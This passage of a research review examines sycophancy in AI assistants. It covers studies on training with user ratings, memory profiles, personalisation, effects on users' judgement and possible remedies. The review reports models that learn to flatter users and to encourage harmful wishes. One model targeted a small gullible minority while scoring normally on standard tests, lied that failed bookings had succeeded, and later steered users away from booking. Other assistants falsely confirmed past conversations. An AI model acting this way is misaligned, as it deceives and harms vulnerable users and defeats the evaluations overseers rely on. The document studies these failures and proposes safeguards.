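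The simulated users asked for emotional support, advice about risky actions, political explanations or help with a booking. At first the model behaved acceptably in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users' harmful wishes and agreeing with extreme political views. In the booking task, the tool failed, but the users could not see the error. They gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

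The team then made most users in the emotional-support task approve of sound advice. A small minority rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them to do harmful things while advising everyone else appropriately. It also did so when the descriptions did not reveal that these users were gullible.

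Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

To make the model safer, Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the emotional-support task, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The team also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

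The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a susceptible minority of users if one exists. It does not measure how often real people reward harmful answers, because the team designed the simulated users to do so. Companies combine users' ratings with other signals, which may prevent the worst results. The team found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

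### What real users approve of

Ratings from real users give some support to the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to hand over moral judgements, or result in actions that did not fit the user's values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

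They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or given up their judgement, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. Approval therefore seems to be a better guide to whether a conversation was harmful once people have discovered the harm.

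These figures are limited because people who rate answers may not be typical users, the software made mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

Anthropic's training method also seemed to limit disempowering answers better than raw ratings would. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people or other raters would prefer. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best ones. The answers it picked were about as likely to be disempowering as the answers overall. Training with such a model may avoid making disempowering answers more common, but it does little to reduce them.

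### Memory, profiles and long conversations

Users cannot fully see what is in an assistant's memory, so it matters whether that memory makes the assistant more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between a chatbot and 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 queries each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on online posts. Other readers had judged the people who wrote these posts to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background information, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile summarising that history.

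| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Estimated change with full history, in percentage points | Estimated change with memory profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

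Memory profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, but the instruction to personalise the answer that came with them may explain part of the increase. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic after long conversations unrelated to the student, so learning about the user is not the only cause. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either kind of information about the user, which suggests developers can avoid the problem.

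Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate explanations of political topics written by two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared full conversation histories with three commercial memory systems. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then asked the model a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

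| Earlier information given to the model | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The notes probably had this effect because they kept the user's opinion but not the assistant's objections to it. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes on the moral questions. Its results hardly changed when the assistant had argued against the user's view, but the switching rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake.

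The large increases were on moral questions, which had answers that most people agreed on. Still, a model that follows a user's stated values has not made the same kind of mistake as one that gives a wrong medical answer. The increase on the science and medical questions was only one to three percentage points, though even that could matter in a widely used medical assistant.

Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user had been right and the model had originally been wrong, stored notes led the model to the correct answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science and medical questions. The full conversation worked about as well on the science and medical questions, at 40%. However, the models often could not tell useful information from a misconception.

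Bensal and colleagues also tested changes to the memory system, including storing the assistant's side of the conversation and keeping a summary of the whole exchange. These changes substantially reduced sycophancy, and the system recalled facts at least as well as existing memory systems. The remedy is promising because it addresses a specific cause and does not require a new model.

Personalisation can also limit what people hear about. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 open-ended requests for advice, using 50 user profiles. They listed the useful options for each person and counted how many the model left out. Across 13 models, they report that profiles and memory worsened this narrowing by an average of 41.7% and increased sycophancy by 61.7%. However, an AI judge scored sycophancy partly by how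 far an answer moved from the general answer towards the user's preferences. The sycophancy figure is therefore better evidence that personalisation changes answers than that it makes 61.7% more of them wrong.

When a user mentions an earlier conversation that never took place, an assistant with memory may also falsely confirm that it did. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes this kind of false agreement in its tests.

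### Effects on people's judgement

The studies of memory measure what assistants say but not what people do with the answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

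After eight exchanges, people whose assistant had endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

This is strong evidence that an assistant's attitude influences people, but weaker evidence that agreement made their judgement worse. The study had no neutral assistant, so criticism may have caused part of the difference. Nobody established who was at fault in the 800 conflicts. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone online readers had judged to be in the wrong, and agreement had a larger effect on how right they felt.

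*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants had a neutral assistant, a sycophantic one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions.

After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. However, the groups did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, time spent with other people or emotional well-being. The harm was therefore small and limited to some outcomes, although the trial could not show what happens over years.

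As the trial went on, people felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Yet neither assistant remembered earlier sessions or learned from its user.

None of these experiments tested the whole loop with real people. Williams et al. let the model adapt but simulated the users, while Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. studied real users with assistants that did not adapt. The evidence for each half of the loop is fairly good, but how strongly the halves reinforce each other is unknown.

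### Why users are poorly placed to notice

A user normally sees one answer from one version of the assistant. They do not see what it would have said without their profile, what it told someone with the opposite opinion, or which useful options it left out. If they doubt the answer and ask again, the same memory will probably shape the new one, so they lack the check a pilot has when comparing a suspect instrument with another.

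Users can also mistake a model's agreement for good judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When people thought an adviser was more objective, its agreement influenced them more.

The GPT-4o update was probably easier to notice than most such changes because it was sudden and affected many people at once. Users could remember how the model had behaved the week before and compare examples with one another. When an assistant slowly becomes more agreeable as it learns about one person, that person can't make these comparisons. The company may also miss the change if it looks only at averages across users.

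### Remedies from human-factors research

Researchers have tested a few of the remedies that designers use for other adaptive systems:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people what kind of adviser they have | Cheng and colleagues labelled the same advice as coming from an AI or a person | People trusted the AI less, but its advice influenced them just as much |
| Make the system seem less like a person | Cheng and colleagues compared a warm style with a neutral, machine-like one | No significant difference in the effect on judgement |
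| Let the person choose, as in adaptable automation | Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants and choose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

The last result is a problem for companies that offer a choice of personalities as a solution. Many people who chose the sycophantic assistant said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. With a choice of personalities, people can have the kind of conversation they want, but those who also want accurate advice are not protected.

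People might have chosen differently if they had known what they were choosing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that future studies test labels describing an assistant's style, prompts that encourage reflection, and warnings about later effects. They expect changes to the models themselves to matter more.

Other remedies from cockpits and control rooms also need testing. An assistant could tell users when a stored preference had changed its answer, or also show the answer it would have given without the profile. Showing both answers seems more useful because users could compare them, but they would have twice as much to read and might pick whichever version they liked. A company could also limit how far an assistant's behaviour may drift from a fixed reference version without a review, which would work even if users did not notice the drift.

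Researchers could measure the effect of the loop itself with the yoked design from the EEG experiments, giving some participants an assistant that adapted to their own reactions and the others one that adapted to a partner's. A difference in judgement between the two groups would probably come from the personal fit. The trial would need an independent measure of good judgement, such as questions with known answers, and a rule for stopping if the assistant began to give harmful advice.
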